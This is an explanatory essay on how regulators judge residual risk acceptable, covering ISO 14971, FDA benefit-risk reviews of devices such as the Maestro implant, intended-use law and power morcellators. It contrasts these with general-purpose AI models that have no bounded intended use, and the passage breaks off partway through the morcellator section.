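# Judging residual risk acceptable when a product has no bounded intended use

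## Residual risk, intended use and general-purpose models

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product after its maker has applied all the protective measures. Every useful product carries some, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. For medical devices, the well-established rule is that manufacturers and regulators accept the remaining risk when the benefit to specified patients, in a specified use, outweighs it. General-purpose AI models, such as those that run chatbots and coding assistants, have no such specified use, but their developers and regulators still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

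Device makers take their vocabulary from ISO 14971, a risk management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2000. ISO confirmed the current third edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), in March 2025. In this edition, *harm* means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. *Risk* is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.

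An infusion pump, which delivers fluids such as drugs into a patient at a controlled rate, shows how the terms are related. The drug in the reservoir is a hazard because too much of it can injure the patient. If a valve breaks and the drug runs freely into the patient's vein, the patient is in a hazardous situation. Whether harm follows depends on the drug, the patient and how soon a nurse notices.

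No manufacturer can bring the risk of an infusion pump to zero. The pump can deliver too much of a drug, and if it is designed to stop at the slightest sign of a fault, it can leave a patient without a drug they need. People can also make mistakes when using it, and the US Food and Drug Administration points out in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* that such use hazards can exist even when a pump operates exactly to specification. Protective measures add risks too. When an alarm sounds too often, for example, nurses learn to ignore it or muffle the speaker.

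Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and safety concerns led to recalls of 87 pump models, according to *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*. The FDA concluded that manufacturers could have prevented many of the injuries by checking their designs better, so these figures overstate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a manufacturer has taken all the care it can.

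### The steps of ISO 14971

The process formally begins with a plan, in which the manufacturer writes down its criteria for how much risk it will accept. ISO requires these criteria to be objective but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer's top management sets the policy behind the criteria, drawing on regulations, other standards and the state of the art. Setting the criteria before the assessment guards against the common temptation to judge the risks tolerable after seeing the finished product.

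The risk analysis itself begins when the manufacturer documents what the device is for. According to ISO, this typically includes the medical indication, patient population, part of the body, users, environment and operating principle. For a pump, the FDA asks where people will use it, how the fluid enters the body, which patients it will treat, and whether it has a specific use, such as letting patients give themselves painkillers. The documented use could be, for example, that trained nurses will use the pump in a hospital to deliver painkillers into the veins of adults.

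In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group behind the standard, explains that a clear statement of intended use also sets the boundaries of correct use, and that any use beyond them is misuse. Manufacturers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, whether deliberate or not. For example, a nurse may press the wrong key, or may bypass the pump's dose limits on purpose because whoever configured them did not have the current treatment in mind. Sabotage usually falls outside the analysis, but van Vroonhoven adds that this is not a fixed rule, since manufacturers can reasonably foresee hacking.

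**Finding hazards.** Next the manufacturer looks for hazards and the chains of events that turn them into hazardous situations. The FDA groups infusion pump hazards under four headings: delivery errors, the wrong therapy, contamination, and traumatic injury such as burns or electric shock. It tells manufacturers to evaluate all of them in the context of the intended users and conditions of use. The hazards of the same pump change with who uses it and where. In the FDA's examples, someone who hangs the pump much higher than the infusion site can cause an unintended flow of drug, and children and pets may tamper with a pump in a home, which is hardly a concern on a surgical ward.

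**Estimating risks.** For each hazardous situation the manufacturer estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability often comes in two parts, which the manufacturer multiplies:

P = P1 × P2

Here P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pump delivers a dose outside the intended range once in 10,000 infusions, and that one such error in 20 injures an adult patient. Harm then occurs once in 200,000 infusions. If the hospital uses the pump on newborns, and one error in four injures a newborn, harm occurs once in 40,000 infusions. The risk is five times as high, although the pump is unchanged. Estimating either probability requires knowing the patient population, and estimating P1 also requires knowing the pattern of use.

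Deliberate attacks are harder to estimate. In *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety*, Pohjosaho, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) observe that ISO 14971 rests on the implicit assumption that causes are not malicious and that analysts can put a probability on harm. Their example is a 2015 finding by security researchers that an intruder on a hospital network could change one pump's dose limits without authentication. Because no frequency data exist for such an intrusion, the framework replaces P1 with a score for how easily someone could exploit the weakness, and P2 with a score for whether staff would notice in time. This usefully brings the attack into the safety analysis, but the product of two scores on a ranking scale is not a probability in the sense that the pump's failure rate is.

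**Comparing with the criteria.** The manufacturer then compares each estimate with the acceptance criteria. Many manufacturers use a chart of probability against severity, divided into zones for negligible risk, risk that requires further reduction, and unacceptable risk. Van Vroonhoven warns that a chart alone does not amount to criteria, which must also account for the applicable regulations and standards. This step also depends on the intended use. The FDA expects the manufacturer to argue that the pump's delivery accuracy suits its indications, including the therapeutic range of any drugs the manufacturer names. A delivery error that makes no difference with a simple hydrating fluid can be dangerous with a drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose.

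When a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer must reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways to do so. The best is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible. Protective measures come second, such as a sensor that detects air in the line, or software that checks each programmed dose against a library of limits. Warnings, instructions and training come last. These choices again depend on the intended use, because the library must contain the right drugs for the intended patients, and instructions that are clear to a nurse may confuse a patient at home.

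After each measure, the manufacturer estimates the risk again and checks that the measure has not created a new one. In the hacking example, Pohjosaho and colleagues have the pump reject unsigned changes, return to its last valid settings and raise an alarm. An attacker who sends repeated bad updates might then lock the pump and interrupt the treatment, which is a new risk the manufacturer has to assess.

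If a residual risk still fails the criteria and further reduction is impracticable, the manufacturer may ask whether the benefits of using the device outweigh it. This is the benefit-risk determination, which regulators carry out in their own ways. The manufacturer must also judge the overall residual risk, because many small risks, each acceptable, can add up to a large one. The 2019 edition ties this overall judgment to the benefits of the intended use. Van Vroonhoven gives three options for a manufacturer whose device fails: modify the device, restrict the intended use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients, or abandon development. A pump that is too risky for newborns can become acceptable, with no change to the hardware, if its manufacturer restricts it to adults.

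A favourable judgment does not settle whether a given patient should have the pump. The ISO standard does not cover decisions about particular clinical procedures, and only a qualified practitioner who knows the patient can make some of them. The manufacturer is responsible for disclosing the significant residual risks so that practitioners can weigh them case by case.

**Monitoring.** After release, the manufacturer collects evidence about how the device performs, looking for hazards it missed, risks that have grown beyond the criteria, benefits smaller than it expected, and newer technology that does the same job with less risk. In the United States, it must also report to the FDA when it learns that a pump may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Any of these findings can lead the manufacturer to reopen the analysis. It compares them with its original account of who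 would use the pump, on whom and for what.

### General-purpose models and their open-ended uses

Developers train a general-purpose model on very large collections of text, images or other data, and the patterns it learns turn out to serve many functions, whereas engineers design a pump for a function they have already chosen. The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models by this breadth. As the European Commission quotes the definition, such a model is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and other firms can integrate it into a variety of products.

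General-purpose models vary in how broad their uses are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts even models that predict the structures of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to several different problems. But the hard cases for risk assessment are the language models that people can ask for almost anything. The report describes use by almost a billion people, and these models account for much of it.

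Users choose the tasks, and nothing in the product confines their requests to purposes the developer had in mind. The developer also cannot always tell good purposes from bad by the ability involved because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, systems that write working software also help to create malware.

Other firms build products on a general-purpose model. Recital 97 of the AI Act describes how developers supply models through software libraries, through interfaces that let other programs call the model, or as downloads, and how others may fine-tune them (train them further) into new models. A firm that builds a tool for summarising patient records can state an intended use for that tool, but the developer of the underlying model may never hear of it. A developer that has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall them, and people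 can run the model where nobody monitors how they use it.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) compares AI models with vehicles. Engineers assess an automated vehicle within an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it should work, and they have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle across all domains. The paper concludes that a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The firm with the patient-records tool can do this, but the model's developer would have an endless list of uses to assess.

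Some of a model's abilities are discovered only after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. This is partly because a model's abilities are not fixed when its initial training ends. Recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing power at the time of use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, points out that new tools or instructions can also change what a deployed system can do, so evidence from one configuration may leave important questions open about another. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so they released the models with added safeguards.

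Developers can still list some uses. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise them to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, including disinformation and help with weapons. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' descriptions of their models' intended uses are uneven, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Part of the gap is therefore due to neglect, and developers could close that part with more effort.

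The other part would remain. A list of examples does not set the limits of intended use, and a task is not misuse just because the list omits it. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, treats an "incomplete usage definition" as a risk in its own right, because the relevant risks change with the use and may be hard to determine if the use is not sufficiently described.

The pump's manufacturer can conclude that, for these patients and this use, the benefit outweighs the remaining risk. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot make the same claim, because the model has no defined group of users or intended use. Developers, regulators and researchers have given four main answers to what judging the risk acceptable can mean in that case: fixed limits that no benefit can override, comparison with the risk of what is already available, an explicit weighing of a model's benefits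 against its risks, and release on conditions that the developer or a regulator can tighten or withdraw.

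## How device regulators weigh benefit against risk

In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell a new high-risk device on the strength of its own judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA has to reach the same judgment from the evidence, using a test that the U.S. Congress enacted in 1976. The test is section 513(a)(2) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which now stands in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*. Under it, the FDA must determine a device's safety and effectiveness:

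- with respect to the people for whom the manufacturer represents or intends it,
- with respect to the conditions of use in its labelling, and
- by weighing any probable benefit to health from that use against any probable risk of injury or illness.

Weighing a device's benefit against its risk requires knowing the patients and the conditions of use, because the benefit depends on a patient's condition and the probability of injury depends on who is treated and how. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), a non-binding guidance, includes a hypothetical brain implant that takes over the memory of people with dementia. The surgery alone causes serious harm in 8% of patients. Patients in the early stages of dementia improve a great deal, while advanced-stage patients barely improve. Both groups would receive the same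 implant and surgery, but the case for accepting the 8% risk is much stronger for early-stage patients, and the FDA suggests labelling the implant for them.

Effectiveness depends on the labelling too. Experts must be able to conclude, normally from well-controlled studies, that the device will do what its manufacturer claims under the labelled conditions. A manufacturer that wants to make a broader claim therefore needs evidence for it.

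The FDA weighs benefit against risk in this way for devices that need premarket approval, including many that sustain life, and for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. It clears many other devices for sale because they are similar to an older device.

### The factors

Neither Congress nor the FDA has specified how much benefit justifies a given amount of risk. FDA guidance lists the factors reviewers should consider but gives no formula for combining them.

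Reviewers describe a benefit by its type, size, probability and duration. They consider size and probability together because a large benefit to a few patients may outweigh risks that a small benefit would outweigh only if many patients received it. Duration matters partly because a treatment that doctors have to repeat can expose the patient to its risks again.

Reviewers consider the severity, number, probability and duration of harms. They include harms from the procedure, such as complications of the anaesthetic, and, for a diagnostic test, the consequences of wrong results. They also consider the combined effect of harms, since several minor ones together can be serious for the patient. The FDA generally counts a risk or benefit as "probable" only if valid scientific evidence supports it, which excludes purely theoretical ones.

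Reviewers then consider how uncertain the evidence is, what other treatments exist, how bad the disease is and what patients think of the trade-off. The FDA's simplified accounts of real decisions give a better idea of how much these can matter:

- It turned down an implanted heart-failure monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital. Implanting it took two days in hospital, and similar devices offered a similar benefit without the procedure.
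- It approved a device for a rare and rapidly fatal cancer, although the device seemed no better than the standard treatment and some doubt remained even about that. The side effects were less severe.
- It turned down a permanent contraceptive implant that had prevented pregnancy over two years with few adverse events. Several doctors had trouble placing it, a few implants had fractured, which no bench or animal test had predicted, and women already had safe and effective alternatives.

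Judged only on how well it worked, the contraceptive seems at least as strong as the cancer device. But the women had good alternatives, while the cancer patients had very little time and no cure. The FDA also notes that the proper weighting of benefit and risk can change once a device is no longer the only treatment available, so an approval does not permanently settle whether that type of device is acceptable.

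Patients with the same disease also differ in how much risk they will take. The FDA defines an unreasonable risk as one that no set of reasonable patients would accept for the probable benefit, so a risk can be reasonable even if only a minority would accept it. When benefit and risk are closely balanced, the FDA can restrict who may use the device, require warnings, or approve it on condition that the manufacturer collects more data.

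### A worksheet from start to finish

FDA reviewers record their reasoning on a worksheet of nine questions, and the guidance includes completed examples. One concerns a proposed blood test for women aged 40 or over whose mammogram shows a lesion in category 4 of BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a finding looks. Doctors currently recommend a biopsy for these women. The manufacturer proposes that those who test negative should wait a few months for further tests instead. In its study, 400 women had both the blood test and a biopsy:

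| Blood test | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97 | 75 | 172 |
| Negative | 3 | 225 | 228 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The reviewer finds evidence of clinical benefit (Question 1), because 228 of the 400 women (57%) could avoid an immediate biopsy. The reviewer rates the uncertainty of that benefit as "high" (Question 2), partly because nobody has shown how the test result relates to the women's later health.

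Question 3 is whether the known risks are more than minimal. They are, because three women with cancer tested negative and would have waited months for a diagnosis. Question 4 is how uncertain the risk is. The manufacturer argues that only 1.3% of women who test negative have cancer (3 out of 228), which is below the 2% expected in BI-RADS category 3, where doctors usually advise waiting. The FDA replies that a missed cancer in category 4 may not have the same consequences as one in category 3, and the reviewer again answers "high". The sample is also small enough that a 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate reaches almost 4%, so the study does not establish that the true rate is below 2%.

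Question 5 is whether the benefits outweigh the risks on this evidence. The test spares 225 women an unnecessary biopsy for every 3 cancers it misses, or 75 women per missed cancer. Whether that is enough depends on how bad a delayed diagnosis is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. The manufacturer has not addressed this, so the reviewer cannot conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The reviewer uses the remaining questions to consider whether anything else could justify approval. On additional considerations (Question 6), the manufacturer has no detailed evidence of what patients would accept, and the FDA notes that patients typically have a low tolerance for late diagnosis of breast cancer. Warnings or training (Question 7) could not make the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about the outcomes of the missed cancers to write useful warnings. The reviewer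 judges that studies after approval (Question 8) would not be enough either, given the uncertainty and the harm a missed cancer can do. The reviewer also finds no evidence of benefit for a modified use (Question 9), so the FDA does not approve the test, though it might consult an outside panel.

The same test would need a completely different analysis if doctors used it on women in category 3. Of 10,000 such women, about 200 would have cancer. If the test's accuracy stayed the same, it would detect 194 of those cancers and also give a positive result to 2,450 women without cancer. Doctors do not normally send women in category 3 for an immediate biopsy, so the test would now cause unnecessary biopsies instead of preventing them, and would speed up cancer diagnoses instead of delaying some.

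The FDA can accept a device despite uncertainty. Another of its worksheets is for an implant that treats a severe chronic condition in patients for whom all other treatments have failed. About 75% of them benefit substantially, but 1% die from the surgery, and the trial lasted only a year. The reviewer cannot conclude in favour of the implant at question 5 or 6, but does so at question 7, once the FDA limits its use to specially trained clinicians. This restriction is decisive, although the worksheet gives no estimate of how far the training would reduce the 1% death rate.

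### The Maestro obesity implant

In January 2015 the FDA approved EnteroMedics' Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals between the stomach and the brain along the vagus nerve. The approval covers adults who have failed at least one supervised weight-loss programme in the past five years and have a body mass index (BMI) of 40 to 45, or as low as 35 if they also have an obesity-related condition.

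The FDA's summary of the evidence, available in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, describes two large trials. In the first, 192 patients with an active implant lost 12.1% of their excess weight in a year, and 102 patients with an inactive one lost 12.0%. EnteroMedics suggested that patients had not worn the external power equipment long enough each day, and ran a second trial with a rechargeable version.

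The second trial had 239 patients. EnteroMedics assigned 162 at random to the working implant and 77 to sham surgery with a device that delivered no current. All of them received weight-loss counselling, and for the first 12 months none knew which device they had. The company had set two targets for effectiveness and one for safety:

- The treated group should lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the sham group. They lost 24.4% against 15.9%, a difference of 8.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 13.9.
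- At least 55% of treated patients should lose a fifth of their excess weight, and at least 45% should lose a quarter. The results were 52.5% and 38.3%.
- Fewer than 15% of treated patients should have a serious adverse event related to the device, its implantation or the therapy. The result was 3.7%, or 8.6% when the analysts included complications of general surgery.

The implant met its safety target and missed both targets for effectiveness. The patients' average excess weight was about 44 kg, so the 8.5-point difference in weight loss was a little under 4 kg. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar did not improve significantly more in the treated group. At 18 months the difference in weight loss had grown to 13.5 points, but by then patients were learning which device they had, and only 55% of the sham group remained in follow-up.

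The FDA asked an outside panel to review the evidence in June 2014. MassDevice (2014) reported that the nine members voted 8–1 that the implant was safe, 5–4 that it was not effective, and 6–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. At least two members who did not vote that the device was effective therefore still voted that its benefits outweighed its risks. According to MDedge's *FDA panel votes favorably on implanted nerve-blocking device for obesity*, those in favour were swayed by the evidence that it worked for some patients and was reasonably safe.

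In *NCHR Testimony to FDA on VBLOC MAESTRO Device*, Doamekpor told the panel that the missed targets were a major concern. Doamekpor spoke for the National Center for Health Research, which takes no money from device companies. The concern is serious because a target, like an acceptance criterion, is a safeguard only if nobody lowers it afterwards. But the 10-point margin was what the trial designers considered a clinically meaningful difference, and the statute did not make it a condition of approval. A benefit smaller than the company hoped for can still outweigh the harms if they are small enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether that much weight loss is worth an operation, and the FDA had asked patients about this.

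Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, surveyed 540 American adults with a BMI of 30 or more. They used discrete-choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical devices that differ in weight loss, risk of death, side effects and other features. From the pattern of choices, researchers can estimate how much of one feature people will trade for another. In a simplified version with only two features, suppose a patient gives each percentage point of weight loss a value of *w*, and each 0.01% of mortality risk a cost of *r*. For a weight loss of *L* points, the highest risk the patient will accept, in units of 0.01%, is:

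M = (w / r) × L

In the survey team's example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death for a loss of about 10% of total body weight that lasts five years.

The FDA considered this survey alongside the trial and the panel's recommendation. In its announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, the agency reported that a group of patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss it would probably bring. In a blog post quoted by JD Supra, the FDA explained that it may approve a device for a subset of well-informed patients who would value its benefits more than its risks. This was the first FDA approval to take such evidence into account, according to *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* by RTI, the research institute that helped to run the survey. RTI adds that nobody can say how much the evidence influenced the decision.

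The trial results do not fit the survey team's example very well. At the trial's average BMI, the treated patients' loss comes to about 9.5% of total body weight, but the sham group lost about 6%, so the implant itself accounts for only 3 or 4 percentage points. The main results covered one year instead of the example's five. None of the 349 patients who received working implants in the two trials died, but that is statistically compatible with a risk of death of up to about 0.9%, 90 times the 0.01% in the example. The survey covers other combinations of risk and benefit, so these differences do not prove that the FDA misread it. But the FDA could learn from the survey only what patients would accept, not whether the implant offered it. The FDA made approval conditional on a five-year study of at least 100 patients.

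### Reducing risk before weighing it

Annex I of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also makes acceptability depend on how the risks compare with the benefits to the patient. It adds an explicit duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", even when the benefits already outweigh them. American practice is somewhat similar, because the FDA says it assesses a device "designed to deliver the most benefit for the least amount of risk".

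Hovestadt recounts in *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence* that the European device directives of the 1990s already required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking account of the state of the art. Taken literally, this duty has no limit, since an infusion pump is safest when it never runs. The 2017 regulation sets a limit by defining the phrase to mean as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio.

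Under British workplace safety law, by contrast, employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They can stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers may use this approach where the law allows it.

A hypothetical device helps 900 of every 1,000 patients and seriously injures 10. A better seal would cut the injuries to 5 but double the price. A lower power setting would cut them to 1, but the device would then help only 600 patients. A regulator that only weighed benefit against risk might accept the device as it is. Under ALARP, the manufacturer would have to fit the seal unless the extra cost was grossly out of proportion to the five injuries prevented per 1,000 patients. Annex I has no such exception for cost, so the manufacturer would have to fit the seal. The manufacturer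 would not have to lower the power if losing the benefit for 300 patients outweighed the injuries avoided.

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers always consider a device's benefits when they judge its overall residual risk, but they consider benefits when judging an individual risk only if that risk fails the acceptability criteria. A device can fail the overall judgment even when each individual risk has passed. If a device has 20 independent hazards, each of which injures one patient in 1,000, about 2% of patients will suffer at least one injury. Annex I likewise requires both the risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

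### Criticisms of the weighing

**Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.** The European standards bodies raised this problem in 2012, in annexes to their edition of ISO 14971 that described where the standard fell short of EU law. The standard appeared to leave manufacturers free to choose their own thresholds, disregard negligible risks, and exclude risks that met the thresholds from the comparison with benefits. The EU directives required them to reduce every risk and weigh all risks together against the benefits. The 2019 edition partly addresses the objection by having manufacturers judge overall residual risk in relation to the benefits.

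Regulators also reply that manufacturers do not make the final decision. The FDA says its premarket review covers the manufacturer's decisions about risk estimation, acceptability, control measures and overall residual risk. But the FDA evaluates these decisions "directly and/or indirectly", so a reviewer may see mainly the results of applying the manufacturer's criteria. In Europe, independent organisations called notified bodies review the manufacturer's assessment for all but the lowest-risk devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. Outside review limits how lenient the criteria can be, but manufacturers of similar devices can still use different criteria.

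Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that charts of probability against severity can rate the smaller of two risks higher. This happens because each box on the chart covers a range. Suppose a manufacturer uses one probability band for harms that affect 10 to 100 patients in 100,000, and calls a harm "moderate" if it means up to 10 days in hospital and "serious" if it means more. Among 100,000 patients, one fault puts 90 in hospital for 9 days each (810 days in total), and another puts 11 in hospital for 11 days each (121 days). The second fault gets the worse rating, although the first causes almost seven times as many days in hospital.

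Van Vroonhoven warns that a chart does not amount to acceptance criteria, which partly addresses the problem. The FDA's worksheet also avoids the simplest form of the problem, because reviewers consider the actual rates and all the harms together instead of reading the result off a chart. However, a manufacturer may already have used a chart to decide which risks to reduce, and the benefit-risk determination comes too late to correct some of the resulting design choices.

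The evidence before approval is often weak. *Strength of Study Evidence Examined by the FDA in Premarket Approval of Cardiovascular Devices* (Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, 2009) examined 78 FDA approvals of high-risk cardiovascular devices from 2000 to 2007. Only 27% of the 123 supporting studies were randomised and 14% were blinded, and 65% of the approvals relied on a single study. The evidence for the Maestro implant was unusually good by comparison, but it still left the long-term benefit and the risk of rare deaths uncertain.

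The FDA answers that clinical trials are only part of the evidence. Engineers can test an implant to destruction or simulate many years of wear, which no one-year trial can do. These tests are good evidence about mechanical failure, although they did not predict the contraceptive implant's fractures. They are weaker evidence about whether patients get better. For that, the FDA relies partly on studies after approval, and the U.S. Code requires it to consider whether controls after marketing could reduce the data it needs beforehand. Patients then get a promising device sooner, but some of them bear risks that a longer trial would have revealed.

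**The final step is a value judgment.** Better data on the breast cancer test would not settle how many biopsies are worth one delayed diagnosis. Ho, Saha and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* that even when a device has the same well-understood benefits and risks for everyone, some patients may think it worthwhile and others may not. A reviewer who approves or refuses such a device is therefore choosing between reasonable views.

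Preference surveys are the FDA's most direct way to replace reviewers' guesses about what patients value with evidence from patients. They are most useful when benefits and risks are closely balanced, or when the benefits come early and the harms much later. The FDA can then approve a device for the patients who want it without claiming that every patient should want it. But the 2016 framework acknowledges that, although a doctor can measure a patient's BMI, a survey of other people generally cannot predict whether that patient is risk-tolerant. The doctor and patient still have to work that out together.

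Few device decisions have used such evidence so far. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five completed decisions that did, and attributed the low number partly to uncertainty about study design and a lack of standards for choosing a method. Researchers continue to produce such evidence. For example, *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss* (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025) used a discrete-choice study of prosthetic attachments to inform FDA decisions. Submitting this evidence is voluntary, so when a manufacturer has none, as with the breast cancer test, reviewers rely on their own judgment of what patients would accept. Even when patients are willing to accept the risks, the FDA will not approve a device unless its benefits outweigh its risks for some definable group of them.

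## Intended use, and devices whose use spread beyond it

The FDA judged the Maestro implant for adults within a certain range of BMI, and the breast cancer blood test for women with a category 4 lesion. Neither judgment covers other patients or purposes. But once a device is on sale, doctors can use it in ways nobody has assessed, so it matters how the law defines the assessed use and what happens when doctors go beyond it.

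### The legal definitions

The current US rule, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling, usually the manufacturer. Regulators infer this intent from evidence, not from what the company's staff privately had in mind. The evidence can include labelling, advertising, statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A company that sold mesh cut to fit the pelvic floor, with tools for inserting it through the vagina, could not easily claim that it intended the mesh only for hernias.

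It is harder to decide what should follow when a company knows that customers use its product for an unlabelled purpose. The National Law Review explains that under the older wording of the FDA's rule, this knowledge could be evidence of intended use. The FDA amended the rule in August 2021. Such knowledge can still count, but it is not enough by itself when health care providers use or prescribe an authorised device in a new way.

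Before a device goes on sale, the FDA typically determines its intended use from the manufacturer's application, especially the draft labelling, and considers wider evidence only later, according to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017). Reviewers may therefore assess a narrower use than the one surgeons later adopt.

The EU uses the term "intended purpose", which Article 2(12) of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, defines by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its clinical evaluation. On this wording, the manufacturer's statements determine the intended purpose, whereas American regulators can also consider other evidence.

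Four other terms are easy to confuse with intended use. The mesh that surgeons used for hernias in the 1990s illustrates all of them:

| Term | Meaning | Hernia mesh in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the manufacturer offers the product for | Repairing abdominal hernias |
| Technical capability | What the product can physically do | Reinforcing many kinds of soft tissue |
| Actual use | What people do with it | Repairing hernias and, in some women, prolapsed pelvic organs |
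| Off-label use | Use of an authorised product outside its authorised labelling | Repairing prolapse |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use outside the intended use that ordinary behaviour makes predictable | Repairing prolapse, once the manufacturer could predict it |

ISO 14971 counts predictable off-label use as misuse, even when it is medically appropriate. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* (Smith and Price, 2025) points out that regulators already accept a gap between capability and intended use in many devices, so medical language models are not unique in having one.

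### When a broad claim covers a particular operation

A manufacturer may state an intended use as broad as "cutting tissue". If it later wants to name a particular operation on the label, the FDA must decide whether the broad claim already covers that operation. If so, the manufacturer can usually show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If not, the operation is a new intended use, and the manufacturer needs premarket approval, with evidence that the device is safe and effective for that operation.

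*General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, explains how the agency decides. It ranks claims for treatment devices by how specific they are. The least specific claims name only a function, such as cutting. More specific claims name a type of tissue, then an organ, then a disease or group of patients, such as removing tumours that have spread to the liver. The most specific claim is that the device improves patients' outcomes, for instance by making remissions last longer.

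A narrow claim can need more evidence than the broad claim that seems to contain it. A test of the blade can show that a device cuts soft tissue, but showing that it treats prostate cancer requires evidence that patients with the disease do better. The FDA therefore decided that a device cleared for destroying soft tissue in urology needed separate approval before its manufacturer could offer it for prostate cancer.

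The FDA considers seven factors, most of which are easier to understand from its own examples:

- **Risk.** A laser for cutting soft tissue does not normally threaten a patient's sight, but it does when surgeons use it to reshape the eye and correct short-sightedness. The FDA treated this as a new use.
- **Public health impact.** A blood test for a rare clotting disorder became a new product, in effect, when its manufacturer offered it for predicting strokes in adults without symptoms.
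- **Existing knowledge.** Catheters for blood vessels in general could be labelled for vessels in the brain, because doctors already had extensive clinical data on that use.
- **Endpoints.** Gynaecologists who freeze a small lesion can check that they have destroyed it. When they freeze the lining of the uterus, success means less menstrual bleeding, so the old measurements no longer apply.
- **Tool or treatment.** A scalpel helps a surgeon perform a task, whereas a machine that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves is the treatment.
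- **Other products.** The specific use may be safe and effective only in combination with a product that the general use does not require.
- **Design changes.** A modification that suits the device to one use may make it less suitable for the others.

The FDA gives no formula or clear-cut rule for combining these factors, and they can support leniency as well as caution. It let manufacturers label condoms for preventing HIV based on an older, general claim about sexually transmitted disease, although HIV was unknown when that claim originated. It did so because the mechanism was identical, the safety record was good and the potential public health benefit was very large. By contrast, it refused to treat liposuction as just another use of the suction devices that clear tissue and fluid during surgery, because removing fat had become the purpose of the operation, large numbers of healthy people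 would undergo it, and no controlled trial had validated it.

The vast majority of applications to add a specific use succeed without premarket approval, though some need clinical data. This is sensible if the factors identify the uses that carry new dangers. But reviewers can apply the risk factor only to risks they know about, and almost everyone had underestimated one of the risks of power morcellators.

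### Power morcellators

A power morcellator is a tube with a spinning blade that cuts tissue into pieces small enough for a surgeon to remove through a small incision. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the device's history in *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017). The FDA cleared 25 power morcellators between 1991 and 2014. It compared the first with a system for cutting tissue in joints, and it found that each of the 25 had the same intended use as the older device it was compared with. The FDA reviewed performance data for 11 of them, on matters such as component wear and electrical safety.

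Fourteen morcellators were labelled for gynaecological procedures and another nine for general surgery, which could include gynaecological procedures. Surgeons who used morcellators on fibroids, which are benign tumours of the uterus, were therefore mostly within the authorised use. The authorised use itself had expanded from joints to the uterus and, with one device in 2000, from removing fibroids to removing the whole uterus.

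An apparent fibroid is occasionally a sarcoma, an aggressive cancer that doctors cannot reliably identify before surgery. A morcellator can scatter it through the abdomen. The FDA had known since 1991 that the devices could spread tissue, and the labelling of 12 of them recommended using a bag when cutting up tissue known or suspected to be cancerous. That advice could not help a woman whose cancer nobody suspected. Doctors assumed that such cases were very rare, with published estimates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

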